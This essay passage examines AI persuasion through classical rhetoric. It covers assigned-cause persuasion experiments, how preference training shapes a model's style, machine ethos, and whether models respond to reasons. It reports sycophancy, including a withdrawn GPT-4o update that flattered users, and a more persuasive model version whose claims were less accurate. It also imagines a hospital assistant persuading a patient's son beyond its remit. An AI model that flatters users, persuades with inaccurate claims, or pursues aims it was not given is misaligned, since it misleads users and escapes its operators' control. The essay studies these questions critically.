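Aristotle defined rhetoric as the ability to see the available means of persuasion, not as success in persuading. He compared it to medicine, in which a doctor can give excellent treatment to a patient who will never recover. The nurse might likewise find the best words for the dying man and fail to comfort him. Persuasion can also succeed without anyone seeing anything about the particular case, as with a catchy advertisement.

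In the 2026 experiments, the researchers chose part of the persuasive strategy for the models. They told the models to provide information because earlier work had found that this changed attitudes most. In the charity experiment, they told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, again because of earlier results. But the models still had some of the skill of persuasion, since they had to find suitable facts and respond to what each participant wrote. The 2025 models were persuasive even without a recommended strategy.

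These experiments do not show whether a model can tell when facts are the wrong way to persuade someone. Always having another statistic helps in a policy debate, but it would be cruel for the ward's assistant to give the dying man 37 facts about family estrangement. The nurse makes one remark about the letter and then stops talking. To test this part of the skill, researchers would have to include conversations in which the best persuader says very little, without telling the model which ones they are.

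### Whose purpose it is

The models did not choose what to argue for in any of the persuasion experiments. This alone doesn't disqualify them as rhetorical agents, because a barrister who defends a client she dislikes is still practising rhetoric. The canvassers were also assigned their causes, and the debaters picked the proposals they expected to argue most persuasively, which may not have been the ones they believed in.

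But the barrister has her own reasons for taking the case, and she can withdraw from it. A model might also refuse to argue for something, but that would not clearly show that it has a purpose of its own. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build models can decide which positions they will argue for. A refusal may therefore serve the developer's purpose instead of the user's.

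Suppose the hospital had asked its assistant only to keep families informed, but the assistant began urging the son to visit because it had concluded that both men might regret it if he didn't. The assistant would then be a much better candidate for having a persuasive purpose. The hospital might reasonably be alarmed, even if it agreed that the son should visit. The persuasion experiments gave the models no chance to choose an audience or a cause, so nothing like this happened in them.

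### Rhetoric that comes from training

A model can also influence people without being asked to persuade them, and some rhetoricians trace this influence to its training. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) examines training on human preferences, which Collins called retrospective socialisation. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict how human annotators would judge an answer, and developers adjust the language model so its answers score well.

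Lodoen and Orchard analyse this process as *procedural rhetoric*, the video game scholar Ian Bogost's term for persuasion through rules and interactions rather than words or pictures. For example, a game in which cities prosper only when taxes are low promotes low taxes without stating an argument for them. Lodoen and Orchard think chatbots similarly promote a certain way of using language. Each fluent answer presents one style as normal, and because the text seems to have no author, users are unlikely to ask whose style it is.

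A model's style is partly that of its annotators, whom developers select. According to Lodoen and Orchard, OpenAI chose annotators for GPT-3 who tended to agree with one another, and they did so 76 per cent of the time. Anthropic's researchers looked for people who wrote well, and those annotators agreed only 63 per cent of the time. "Human preferences" therefore means the preferences of a small, selected group whose members often disagreed.

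The analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how much chatbots change anyone's habits or beliefs. It also uses "argument" in an unusually broad sense. An annotator who prefers the clearer of two summaries isn't trying to convince the public of anything, and a style can spread without anyone recommending it, as an accent does. But Lodoen and Orchard are right that training can give a model's output a slant that no user requested and no single person intended.

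The 2025 experiments give some idea of how much training can matter. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size. The newer one, which OpenAI trained differently in the later stages, was 3.5 points more persuasive. They estimated that using 100 times as much computing power as the largest current models would add 3.2 points. The newer version's share of accurate claims was also about 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed, so it is unclear whether training on human preferences was responsible.

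Gottschling and Kramer (2025), in *Persuasive Surfaces and Calculating Machines*, treat AI-generated text as a probable recombination of a culture's dominant commonplaces. They argue that it can look persuasive without any agent's intention behind it, and they want an idea of authorship that covers people and machines together. Gottschling, in *Rhetoric and Generative AI*, likewise rejects the choice between calling AI a neutral tool and an autonomous agent. He describes writing with a language model as a process in which human intention and machine probability shape each other.

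This fits the charity experiment well. The researchers chose the cause and the strategy, Anthropic's training affected how the model wrote, and the model wrote the sentences. None of them was the speaker in the way a canvasser is. She has agreed to raise the money, she chooses the words, and a donor who feels misled can ask her to explain both.

### Earning trust and borrowing it

Hinton thinks a machine can have ethos. For Aristotle, ethos comes from the speech itself, so all ethos is in a sense artificial, and Hinton sees no obvious reason why machines couldn't produce it. He says that some sources of trust, such as access to the relevant facts, apply to machines much as to people. Others are "parasitic" on human ethos. Listeners can learn something about a person's background or feelings from a reassuring accent or a warm tone, but from a machine's voice they learn only what its designers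 chose. Hinton concludes that a machine may be credible for its knowledge, but can have virtue and goodwill only by analogy.

Hinton also finds it paradoxical that people go on using chatbots despite many warnings about their mistakes. In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard made a factual mistake about the James Webb telescope, and shares in Google's parent company fell by more than 7 per cent in a day. Lawyers have nevertheless continued to file documents that cite cases a chatbot invented. Hinton suggests that users are more impressed by how credible a machine seems in conversation than by its reputation. He expects them to forget about its makers, his "zero persona", much as someone who has driven a car for years stops thinking about the manufacturer's public image.

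The charity experiment partly supports him. Participants rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional canvassers. They didn't know it was an AI, so some may have been trusting a person who did not exist. Telling them may not have made much difference, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive.

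Hinton goes too far when he says that if people perceive a connection with a machine, a connection exists. Victims of romance fraud perceive one too. Ethos explains why people trust a speaker, but they can still be wrong to do so. A machine could earn trust in its knowledge through a record of being right, which people could check. It is harder to see how it could earn trust in its goodwill if it wishes nobody well. When the ward's assistant writes that it is sorry about the son, the words are comforting because people who say them are often sorry.

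The message may still have real goodwill behind it, because the hospital may want the man to be at peace. But a company could send him the same words to keep him paying for a companion chatbot. To judge whether the machine's advice is well meant, he would have to think about the people behind it, whom Hinton expects users to forget.

### Reasons and pressure

A canvasser sometimes leaves a conversation persuaded by the other person. Riggs held that a moral agent must be open to persuasion in this way, and the same requirement is plausible for anyone who claims to argue in good faith. The experiments could not show whether the models met this requirement, because the researchers had told them which position to defend. A participant's best objection could change a model's next reply but not the position it defended. The human persuaders also had to keep arguing for their side, but they could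 change their minds afterward.

In ordinary use, models often change their answers too easily. They may abandon a correct answer merely because a user objects, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training on human preferences can easily have this effect, since most people like to hear that they are right.

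*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) instead studies debates on moral questions between language models with assigned personas. The researchers tracked each model's confidence in its verdict from the first turn to the last. The order in which the models spoke had no significant effect on their confidence or on whether they reached agreement. This is mildly encouraging, because speaking order has no bearing on which verdict is right. But a change in confidence doesn't show whether a good argument or repetition caused it.

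Researchers could test whether a model responds to reasons by asking it the same question several times. One user would offer a sound objection, another would offer an unsound one just as confidently, and a third would only repeat that the model was wrong. A model that responded to reasons would reconsider after the sound objection and otherwise keep its answer. But it would be unfair to require this every time. Inaccurate claims moved people in the persuasion experiments about as much as accurate ones did, and nobody concludes that those people cannot respond to reasons.

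Being persuadable also means being able to give up the attempt to persuade. If the dying man asks the nurse to wait until Thursday, she can drop the subject. An assistant instructed to get him to accept the truth tonight could use his request only to choose its next argument. The hospital could instead allow the assistant to abandon its aim when he gave it a good reason. The assistant would then have some control over its own purpose, unlike the models in the experiments.
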